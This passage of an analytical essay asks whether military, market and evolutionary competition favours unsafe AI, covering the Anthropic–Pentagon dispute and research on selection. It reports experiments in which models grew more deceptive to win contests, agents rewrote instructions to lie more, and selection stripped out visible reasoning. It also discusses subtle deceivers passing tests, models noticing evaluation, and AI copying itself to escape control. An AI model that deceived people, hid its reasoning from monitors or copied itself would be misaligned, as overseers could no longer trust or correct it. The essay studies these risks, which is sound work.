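The Pentagon's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, issued by Secretary Pete Hegseth on 9 January 2026, focuses much more on speed. (The Defense Department has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) It describes military AI as a race and tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". It also sets a goal of deploying the newest AI models within 30 days of public release.

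The strategy doesn't define alignment, so the phrase may cover anything from a model with unintended goals to one that refuses too many requests. But if the phrase has its plain meaning, an armed force has announced that it would rather use a poorly aligned system than wait for a better one. The strategy gives no example of a country that lost a war by waiting. Directive 3000.09 remained in force, so an officer following both documents would have to move fast and still test every autonomous weapon under realistic conditions.

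Chinese officials talk more about control. The government's Global AI Governance Initiative, from October 2023, says that AI should remain under human control. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

China's proposals for other weapons are weaker than they sound. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, indiscriminate, free of human involvement from start to finish, impossible to stop, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon with a working off switch would not fit that description. In February 2026, neither China nor the United States joined the 35 countries that endorsed a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain.

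Public statements reveal little about what either army would do in a war, but they suggest that both governments want to be able to stop their own weapons and don't want outside rules on how to do it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military use allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

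In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei wrote that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Hegseth's January strategy then required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

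On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If he did not, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or it might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

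Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave agencies like the Pentagon six months to replace them. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. In early March, he formally labeled Anthropic a risk under two laws. The day after Hegseth signed the decision, his under secretary, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

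OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI said the contract allowed all lawful uses but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, and that it barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. That last limit depends on a policy the Pentagon can change. OpenAI also said it would keep its own safeguards and run the models on its own cloud service. In a memo to employees, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater".

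xAI had reportedly already accepted the "all lawful uses" standard. By June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use.

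### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because each label came under a different law. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. In Washington, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the other label. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". The court ruled against Anthropic two to one on 25 September.

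| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | An adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who might manipulate a system so that it doesn't work as needed, even with good motives |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not after delivery, and the Pentagon tests each new version | Yes, by training restrictions into new versions |
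| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticizing the government | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Struck down one label and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors | Upheld the other label |

The government and Anthropic did not disagree mainly about the facts about Claude. In San Francisco, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Michael had at first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but the government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it can't reach a model after delivery. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a later version.

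The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that have stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The majority considered the ordinary training of a new version enough to justify the supply label. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate, deceptive sabotage, not a supplier openly enforcing its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

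On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that a bipartisan group of former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to do so. The label upheld in September remains in place for now.

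### Limits on use and limits in the model

The restrictions that started the dispute were contract terms. They didn't change Claude's behavior, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Removing them would not have made Claude faster or more capable, so the dispute is not a case of a customer rejecting an alignment method because it made the product worse.

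The Pentagon seems to have liked Claude. Anthropic said that, apart from the dispute over restrictions, it had received only positive feedback from government customers on Claude's performance, and Hegseth himself spoke of its "exquisite capabilities". Anthropic gave Claude alignment training throughout this period, and that training evidently didn't make the model uncompetitive for military work.

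Refusals that Anthropic trains into the model are harder to classify as aligned or misaligned, because the developer and the users intend different things. In 2025, a public version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A model that declines a dangerous biology question may be working as its developer intended, but a government scientist would see the refusal as a failure.

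An army will probably welcome training that makes a model follow orders more reliably, but it has much less reason to accept training in principles that might lead the model to refuse an order. Anthropic uses a written constitution to teach Claude both helpfulness and values such as respect for privacy, so a ruling against trained-in restrictions could affect how Anthropic aligns its models as well as the terms of its contracts. A developer that wanted military customers could train a separate model that refuses less often, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, its version for national security agencies.

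Both sides of the dispute appealed to control. Anthropic didn't want Claude to run autonomous weapons because it considered the model unreliable. At the May hearing in Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas also worried that the model was "still unpredictable" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), but he concluded that the Pentagon could therefore exclude it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations if it keeps a say over lawful uses, so on this view a commander can't fully control a weapon if its maker sets conditions on its use.

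The concern is reasonable, since no army would buy a rifle whose manufacturer could veto its targets. But it justifies switching suppliers, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, rather than punishing the first one. Switching also wouldn't make the replacement model more predictable. If the Pentagon distrusts every black-box model, it has a reason to pay for methods that reveal what any supplier's model will do.

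The punishment was far larger than the lost sale. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at the rate of early 2026. Anthropic told the court in San Francisco that reinstating the measures challenged there would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Most of that loss would come from the government's power over other companies' choices. The selection argument usually treats such power as a possible remedy for competition, but here a government used it against a developer that had accepted limits.

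Anthropic kept the limits anyway, though that same week it gave up another restraint. Its revised safety policy, in which it dropped its promise to pause, took effect on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. Refusing a customer, like pausing alone, leaves rivals free to step in, but it keeps Anthropic's own model out of uses the company considers unsafe or wrong.

### Does competition select among states?

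The Pentagon could plan to replace a supplier within about seven months, but replacing a state is much harder. The models of racing firms described earlier can also represent two hostile states, but they explain what rivals choose, not which rivals survive.

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that competition makes states alike. A state that falls behind in weapons or organization puts itself in danger, so states copy the most successful ones. Waltz thought this could happen even though states, unlike many firms, rarely cease to exist.

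Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) counted 66 states that lost their independence between 1816 and 2000, most of them through force, but very few of the violent cases came after 1945. South Vietnam disappeared in 1975. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but an American-led coalition restored Kuwait's independence within seven months. Fazal attributes much of the decline to an international norm against conquest, which the United States in particular supported. States that want to control a neighbor have more often replaced its government than abolished the country.

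Fazal also found that states lying between two rivals were especially likely to die. Conquest selects for unsafe AI only if careful states are the ones that disappear. If a country dies mainly because it lies between Germany and Russia, its death is weak evidence about whether it was too cautious about its weapons.

Waltz and Fazal can both be right, because fear of conquest can make states copy one another even if few are conquered. The military version of the selection argument therefore depends far more on imitation and fear than on elimination. But the norm that protects weak states could fail, and a state with much better AI might be able to defeat states that nuclear weapons or allies now protect.

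Careful states have more room if armies change by copying successful rivals than if the less competitive states are eliminated. To copy a successful army, a state has to see which army succeeded and work out why. That is hard because wars between powerful states are rare, and the winner may have had more money, better allies or more shells. An army that saw a rival win with fast autonomous weapons would probably want them too, but it could add an off switch. If it saw those weapons attack their own side, it might copy the rival's safeguards instead.

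But governments also copy what they expect a rival to do. The January strategy called for speed before anyone had shown that a less careful army would win. A government that fears defeat may consider this prudent, since a war could start before that evidence exists. Its rival may then take the decision as proof that it has to hurry too.

Governments can try to spread caution by sharing safety technology with rivals. In the 1960s, American officials told the Soviet Union about their nuclear locks, hoping it would adopt something similar. They gave up no military advantage, because a Soviet weapon that couldn't go off without permission would make the United States safer. An alignment method that prevents accidents without making weapons more powerful would be just as sensible to share with an enemy. If the method also made weapons more effective, as training on human preferences made chatbots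 more useful, a government would be much more reluctant to share it.

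## Do competing AI systems evolve toward unsafe behavior?

Unsafe AI systems could outcompete safer ones even if no developer ever decided to skip an alignment method. Developers copy and build on whatever users prefer, so unsafe behavior in popular systems could spread to others, much as a trait spreads among animals.

### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin described three conditions for evolution by natural selection:

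1. Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
2. Inheritance: offspring tend to resemble their parents.
3. Differences in success: some members survive and reproduce more than others because of how they differ.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that this definition doesn't depend on DNA or even on life. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI development meets all three conditions. A separate popular essay, *The Selfish Machine*, gives an example of each: GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini differ from one another; GPT-2 led to GPT-3, which led to GPT-3.5; and companies with the best systems win while the others fall behind.

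The conditions can also hold inside one company. Suppose it runs several purchasing agents with slightly different instructions. If managers copy the instructions of whichever agents save the most money, the agents evolve even though the AI model behind them never changes.

Hendrycks expects evolution to favor "selfish" systems, which spread their own design at the expense of others. They don't have to intend this, just as the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, intends nothing when it makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to swallow them both. But this definition is so broad that an AI that takes over someone's job often counts as selfish, even if it does exactly what its owner wants. Evidence that selection favors selfish systems would therefore not show that it favors misaligned ones.

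Hendrycks also makes a narrower argument, that weak constraints beat strong ones because they leave more options. Suppose one purchasing agent must never break the law, while another must only avoid getting caught. The second has every option the first has and more, so its best option is always at least as good. On most orders the two agents behave identically. But if forging a safety certificate would save $2,000 on each of ten orders a year, the second agent finishes the year $20,000 ahead, and managers copy it.

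This assumes that the second agent uses its extra options well. If each forgery has a 10% chance of costing the company $30,000, the ten forgeries cost $30,000 a year on average, which is more than they save. An agent that misjudges the risk then does worse than one that can't forge. A strict rule can also create options, since a supplier may give credit to an agent that never lies and demand cash from one that might. Weakly constrained agents therefore have an advantage mainly where nobody punishes the forbidden actions and outsiders can't tell the two kinds of agent apart.

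### Two things to measure

The economist Tyler Cowen asked for a formal model. Evolutionary biology has a very general one, the Price equation, which Hendrycks cites to show that Darwin's logic extends beyond biology. Let z measure a trait, such as 1 for a purchasing agent that bluffs and 0 for one that doesn't. Let w be the number of copies that an agent leaves in the next generation, w̄ the average of w, and Δz the average difference between an agent and its copies. From one generation to the next, the average of z changes by

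Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

The first term is positive if agents with the trait leave more copies. The second is the change that happens during copying.

Suppose 50 of a company's 100 agents bluff. Managers make an average of 1.2 copies of each bluffing agent, because those agents get better prices, and one copy of each honest agent. The next generation has 60 bluffing agents and 50 honest ones, so the bluffing share rises from 50% to 54.5%. If someone checks the copies and corrects one bluffing agent in ten, 54 of the 110 agents still bluff, and the share falls to 49.1% even though bluffing still gets better prices.

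The earlier share equation corresponds to the first term alone because it assumes careful and careless developers never change. Beyond Lewontin's three conditions, Hendrycks's conclusion requires that unsafe agents leave more copies and that whoever makes the copies doesn't correct the problem fast enough to cancel this advantage.

### Selection by breeders

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but consider them only a minimum. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they argue that evolution can be Darwinian to different degrees. In the most Darwinian cases, offspring inherit their traits from one or two parents and differ from them in small ways that nobody planned. AI developers make large changes deliberately, borrow ideas from competitors, and can partly predict what a change will do.

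They compare this to domestication. According to Human Progress, an animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction. Breeders rarely let a dog reproduce after it has attacked a person, so competition among dogs has favored gentleness toward people. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most roam freely.

If customers want obedient, helpful AI systems, fierce competition between AI companies could make those systems more docile. Boudry wrote in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* that "everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction". A breeder can influence both terms of the Price equation by deciding which systems to copy and by changing the copies.

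Boudry and Friederich also concede to Hendrycks that if superintelligent AI systems reproduced without human supervision, selection could make them dominant and power-hungry, and they might then resist being reprogrammed or switched off. Boudry and Friederich deny only that competition between companies is already this kind of evolution.

### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, drew a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. In "breeder" scenarios, people decide what counts as success and control copying. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. Digital ecosystems have produced cheating, parasitism and deception even among very simple programs. One such ecosystem is Tierra, in which programs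 copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

But Müller and colleagues don't think breeding is safe either. AI developers breed for intelligence, which might help a system deceive them, whereas farmers bred animals for traits like the taste of their milk, which don't help an animal escape. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* also reports the scientists' warning that imperfect control favors whatever can evade it, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria.

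For example, suppose 100 versions of a model deceive users, 90 of them crudely and 10 subtly. A developer's tests catch 90% of the crude deceivers and 10% of the subtle ones, so the developer discards 82 versions. This is worthwhile, but half of the remaining 18 are subtle deceivers. If the developer derives a new generation from those 18, the same tests would catch only 50% of it, down from 82%.

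In July, PNAS published a letter from Boudry, who agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought Müller and colleagues had exaggerated how close it was. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of the letter, gives chess computers as a counterexample. For decades, programmers have selected them for skill, and they now far outplay every human, yet they are no harder to control.

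The example shows that ability doesn't automatically bring a desire to escape. But a chess program has no information about the people who run it and can only play chess, so it couldn't escape even if it had a motive. A purchasing agent that reads email, writes code and spends money has more means of escape. To escape on its own initiative, a system needs both the ability and a motive. Müller and colleagues worry mostly about the ability, while Boudry mostly doubts that a system would have the motive.

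Müller and colleagues also objected that the comparison with breeding assumes central control, whereas some users of open-weight models will select for engagement, for evading filters or for skill at hacking. Boudry replied that selection by many people is still breeding. Countless people with different tastes bred dogs and crops, which made the results more varied. If someone breeds an AI to be addictive, Boudry blames that person's greed, as one would blame a tobacco company for its cigarettes.

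This is a good answer if the AI does what its breeder wants, because the problem is then misuse. It is less convincing if breeding for one trait also produces another that the breeder didn't want, as when people bred pugs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe.

They also disagree about how close today's methods are to an ecosystem. Müller and colleagues consider the Darwin Gödel Machine a step toward one. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Boudry points out that its human designers chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce, and that none of the agents copies itself in the outside world.

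Researchers also disagree about borrowing between designs. Boudry and Friederich think it makes AI evolution less Darwinian, since lineages become tangled and selection acts less strongly on any one of them. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes the other side's view that an AI could look for code that helps it replicate and add it to itself, as bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. The spread of antibiotic resistance suggests that making evolution less Darwinian doesn't necessarily make it safer.

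### The reply and Boudry's answer

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that developers can judge complex systems only by their behavior, so even controlled breeding could miss a rare catastrophic failure, just as military exercises could. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledged that evolution hadn't produced this ability, but said it could lead to an ecosystem. They argued for acting before there is proof because the possible harm includes the collapse of society.

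Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objected that precaution can also do harm. Fear of nuclear power, for example, led to more deaths from fossil-fuel air pollution. He agreed that people will have to judge AI systems by their behavior, but noted that people bred dogs successfully for millennia without understanding genetics. He also argued that a deceptive language model isn't pursuing an interest of its own, because whether it deceives anyone has no effect on its future copies.

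The last claim is too strong. Training on users' ratings made GPT-4o more flattering, and selection may similarly favor a model that fakes a test result over one that honestly reports failure. Deception can spread this way even if the model doesn't care whether anyone copies it. The comparison with dogs also has a weak point, because a dog doesn't know when a breeder is testing it, while some Claude models in the British AI Security Institute's replays said that they were being tested.

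Both sides would ban the release of AI agents that copy themselves. They disagree about what would happen if some got out anyway. Szathmáry warned that evolving AI might replace humans or at least dominate them. Boudry expects a long arms race, as with computer viruses, in which obedient AI systems help hunt down the runaways. He notes that predators rarely wipe out their prey, although he admits that humans drove several large animal species to extinction. His optimism depends on the obedient systems being at least roughly as capable as the runaways.

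Boudry reasonably held that deception is Darwinian only if deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass their deceptiveness on. No experiment described below meets this whole standard, but each tests part of it.

### Models tuned to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for an electronic product from Amazon. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 customers with different personalities, who chose between the pitches. El and Zou trained the model on the winning pitches. A second training method also taught it to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. In the other tasks, the models wrote campaign statements for political candidates or social media posts about news stories. The models were told to stay truthful,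 and GPT-4o checked whether they did.

El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The first method raised Llama's share of sales contests won by 6.3 percentage points and made deceptive pitches 5.7% more common. The second raised that share by 5.9 points and made deceptive pitches 14.0% more common, but this was a rise from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or only about three more in every thousand.

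These are the results of the second method in all three tasks:

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive pitches or disinformation, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
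| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases and nearly tripled in one, but falsehoods and success didn't always increase together. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate, while Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive with almost no gain in sales. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, rather than with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the change could come from the training itself instead of the audience's preferences.

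The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers and voters defined by facts such as age and income instead of personality. Deceptive marketing still rose, by 18% on average across both models and methods, but election disinformation didn't change on average.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. But they only read the descriptions. In one example, a model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, though the product information didn't mention it. A buyer who received a case made of something else could return it, and El and Zou suggest that training with real users might therefore produce less deception.

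### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a client wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder can build it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the other needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can meet both terms, so both have a reason to lie. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only what the bidders said, and an auditor, who knew the truth.

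After a bidding session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions to do better. When the original instructions said nothing about deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% after the rewrite, and the share of its turns containing a lie rose from 64% to 78%. Qwen3-Max's win rate rose from 8% to 44%, and its share of turns containing a lie rose from 52% to 68%. All six models won more often and lied in more of their turns.

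However, 84% to 94% of the agents' sessions already contained at least one lie before any rewriting. The rewrite may have made them better at selling in general, with the extra lies accounting for only part of the improvement. The starting win rates are also puzzling, because the client had to choose one of two bidders, yet the two bidders' win rates added up to 12% at most.

Ying and colleagues also advised some agents to be honest. In a smaller test with ten scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract after this advice. It lied in fewer of its turns, but it and another model, Kimi K2, each made more than five false claims per session, while agents without the advice made fewer than four. The test therefore can't show how an honest bidder would have done.

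Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which normally means that once everyone uses it, a rare alternative can't spread. Their experiment doesn't test this, because each agent rewrote its instructions only once and no population of agents reproduced or died out. The client also never discovered the lies, whereas a real client would notice on day 15 that there was no shop and might warn others.

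### Markets where agents go bankrupt

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a population that meets all of Lewontin's conditions. Each market had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

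In one market, agents were fined 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid nothing for errors but one unit for each token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the program chose one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and Claude created a replacement by varying the survivor's instructions. The agents never learned the payment rules or their results, so they couldn't plan around them.

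Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a comparison without money. In each round, the program replaced two randomly chosen agents with altered copies of other randomly chosen agents. This shows what happens when the instructions change but nothing favors one set of instructions over another. They ran each version of the experiment ten times.

| Market | Correct answers, first → last round | Tokens per answer, first → last round |
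|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No money, random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

An agent in the first market needs to be right 80% of the time to break even. At the starting accuracy of 37%, it loses 215 units per round on average and would typically be bankrupt after five rounds. In the second market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer. The average agent was still losing 60 units per round at the end, so agents were still under pressure to write less.

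Accuracy collapsed in the second market because Claude solves these problems better when it writes out the steps, which uses more tokens. The market did not penalize correct answers themselves. Among all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. Biologists call such traits correlated because selecting for one also changes the other. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder.

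The rise to 67% in the comparison wasn't statistically significant and could be chance, but Claude may tend to improve instructions whenever it rewrites them. Some of the improvement in the first market may therefore have nothing to do with selection. The collapse in the second market is better evidence of selection, because it went in the opposite direction.

Wrong arithmetic isn't itself dangerous, and few real customers would keep paying for answers that are wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues also tested only one model on one kind of task. But the surviving instructions in the second market included phrases like "no reasoning, no steps shown, no explanation". Anyone monitoring these agents' reasoning would have had nothing to read, because written reasoning cost money, even though nobody had selected against monitoring.

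The experiment also shows a gap in the comparison with domestication. People set all the rules, so the experiment was breeding rather than an ecosystem. Pilgrim and colleagues expected the collapse because they already knew that reasoning improves accuracy, but a company trying to save money might not know what else its cuts would remove.

### Changing what spreads

Accurate agents can survive in a market that charges for tokens if the fine for errors is high enough. In the last round, a careful agent wrote 443 tokens on average and was wrong 6% of the time, while a terse one wrote 160 and was wrong 90% of the time. Careful work therefore costs 283 units more in tokens and avoids 0.84 errors per problem, so it pays if the fine for an error is more than about 337 units. A fine of 500 would be enough, but the payment per answer would also have to rise or every agent would go bankrupt.

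If customers notice only one error in ten, the fine has to be ten times as large, about 3,370 units. Competition can therefore favor careful or careless agents in the same market, depending on the size of the fine and how often customers notice errors.

Whoever controls copying can also refuse to copy a particular agent. The instructions in Pilgrim and colleagues' markets were in plain English, so a person could have read "Silence is mandatory" and refused to copy that agent, however profitable it was. This is harder when the inherited part is a model's parameters, which nobody can simply read, and impossible if no one knows a copy exists.

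Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking a system for five things:

1. It can create new copies or instances of itself.
2. Its instructions, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
3. Something changes them, such as rewriting or further training.
4. Some versions do better than others, for example in tests or in the market.
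5. It can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers.

The first item distinguishes a supervised purchasing agent from a runaway one. If managers choose which instructions to copy, the agents can still evolve, but the managers can stop the process. If an agent can rent a computer and start a copy of itself, the managers may no longer be able to stop it. Rana and Singh would therefore forbid agents from obtaining cloud computing on their own and require developers to record where each version came from.

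A company that sells access to its models can follow such rules for the copies it runs, but the rules would be much harder to enforce on the thousands of users who modify open-weight models. If those users' choices eliminate a trait that makes models less competitive and mainly protects other people, nobody can restore it.

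## Does selection have time to work before or during AI takeoff?

In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, charging for tokens ruined the agents' accuracy within 25 rounds. A computer can run those rounds back to back, but companies that develop AI compete much more slowly. Step 5 of the selection argument is that the advantage of skipping an alignment method lasts long enough for unsafe systems to dominate. Whether it does depends partly on how strongly markets favor the better competitor. It also depends on how soon takeoff comes, because AI that outperforms human researchers could change the competition or end it.

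### How weak market selection can be

Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that markets can select firms even if nobody in them knows what works, because only profitable firms survive. In one of his examples, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has gas stations. Before long, only the travelers on that road are still moving. Similarly, careless AI developers could prosper without ever having decided that safety was a waste of money.

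Alchian also pointed out that a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. In a race, someone wins "even if all the competitors loaf". So an alignment method that every developer uses puts none of them at a disadvantage, however expensive it is.

Luck can hide a real advantage for a long time. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and the players in front would look very skilled.

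AI has so few frontier developers that luck could easily outweigh a small handicap. In the earlier example, two developers start at the same size, and one doubles every period while its careful rival grows by 90%. Suppose luck also moves the ratio of their sizes up or down by about 30% in a typical period. The careful developer would then have a 29% chance of being larger after 10 periods and a 13% chance after 43.

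The economist Sidney Winter objected in the 1960s that profits and losses alone are not enough for selection. A profitable firm must also keep doing what made it profitable and use its profits to grow. If a developer succeeds through one lucky decision that it never repeats, its growth doesn't spread the way it made that decision.

Winter and Richard Nelson later built a model that meets these conditions. Firms in the model grow by reinvesting their earnings, and those that maximize profit eventually dominate (Blume and Easley 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). But the model keeps prices fixed. Nelson and Winter recognized that the most profitable way to run a firm may change with market conditions, and Blume and Easley showed in 2002 that inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones when prices respond to what firms do.

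An accident could change the value of an alignment method in this way. Suppose the careless developer doubles in size in nine periods out of ten, but in the tenth an accident scares off customers and it grows by only 20%. The careful developer grows by 90% every period. After ten periods they are again almost exactly the same size, because the bad period has cancelled the lead the careless developer gained in the other nine.

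But if takeoff comes after three periods, and the chance of an accident is 10% in each, the careless developer has a 73% chance of reaching takeoff without one. Rare accidents can therefore make carelessness unprofitable in the long run but do little to discourage it in a short race.

### Factories that stay inefficient

Factory data suggest that selection is often weak. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, compared plants within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, such as saw blade manufacturing (Syverson, 2012, *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*). On average, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India, the average ratio was above five to one.

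Syverson (2004) found a ratio of nearly two to one between the 75th and 25th percentiles of output per worker, which also depends on how much machinery each worker has. The 1.92 figure adjusts for machinery and materials. If anything, it is too low, because it measures output by revenue, and efficient plants tend to charge lower prices.

These gaps last for years, but the same plants don't always stay at the top or bottom. On average, a plant keeps 60% to 80% of its advantage or disadvantage (measured as a logarithm) after one year and 8% to 33% after five. More productive plants are also more likely to survive, which Syverson describes as true in virtually every country, period and industry studied. So selection does happen, but too slowly to stop new gaps from replacing the old ones.

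OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, so a company that uses it gets about 83% (1/1.2) as much from each chip as rivals that don't. That gap looks small next to the gap between plants, where the 10th-percentile plant gets only 52% as much from its inputs as the 90th-percentile plant.

Inefficient plants can survive because selection acts on profit, which depends on more than efficiency. In 2008, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson published a study of American plants that make nearly uniform products, such as concrete and sugar. They separated each plant's output from its prices and found that demand mattered more than efficiency for a plant's survival. A concrete plant with old equipment can stay open if it is the closest to the building sites.

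A careful AI developer with loyal customers could survive an alignment tax for the same reason. But a developer whose chatbot flatters its users could also survive, because users like being flattered.

### Why AI markets may move faster

Concrete hardens within hours, so a plant competes only with the few others within driving distance. AI companies, by contrast, can sell to customers almost anywhere, and many customers can switch models by changing a few lines of code. AI products also don't last long. For example, Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 about two months after the model first set a record.

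Investors can speed up selection further. Blume and Easley describe how a market could eliminate a firm that runs out of its own earnings or can't raise money from others. Running out of earnings takes time because the firm has to lose money first. But investors look ahead, so a developer that seems likely to fall behind could lose funding for its next chips while its current model is still selling well.

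Investors don't always favor the better company, though. If they are all rational and can trade freely against every risk, a wasteful firm never gets any money, and selection is instant. But if some investors have mistaken beliefs, whether the firms they back survive depends on how long those investors last, and in some models overoptimistic investors outlast rational ones. Enthusiastic investors could therefore keep either a reckless or a careful developer going.

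AI companies' relative positions can change quickly. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two companies started with equal revenue and grew 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, the slower one would have 26% of their combined revenue after one year and 11% after two.

The faster-growing company here is the one that presents itself as more careful. This shows that other differences between developers can matter much more than a modest alignment tax, though it doesn't prove that caution helps a company grow.

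### The market-share clock

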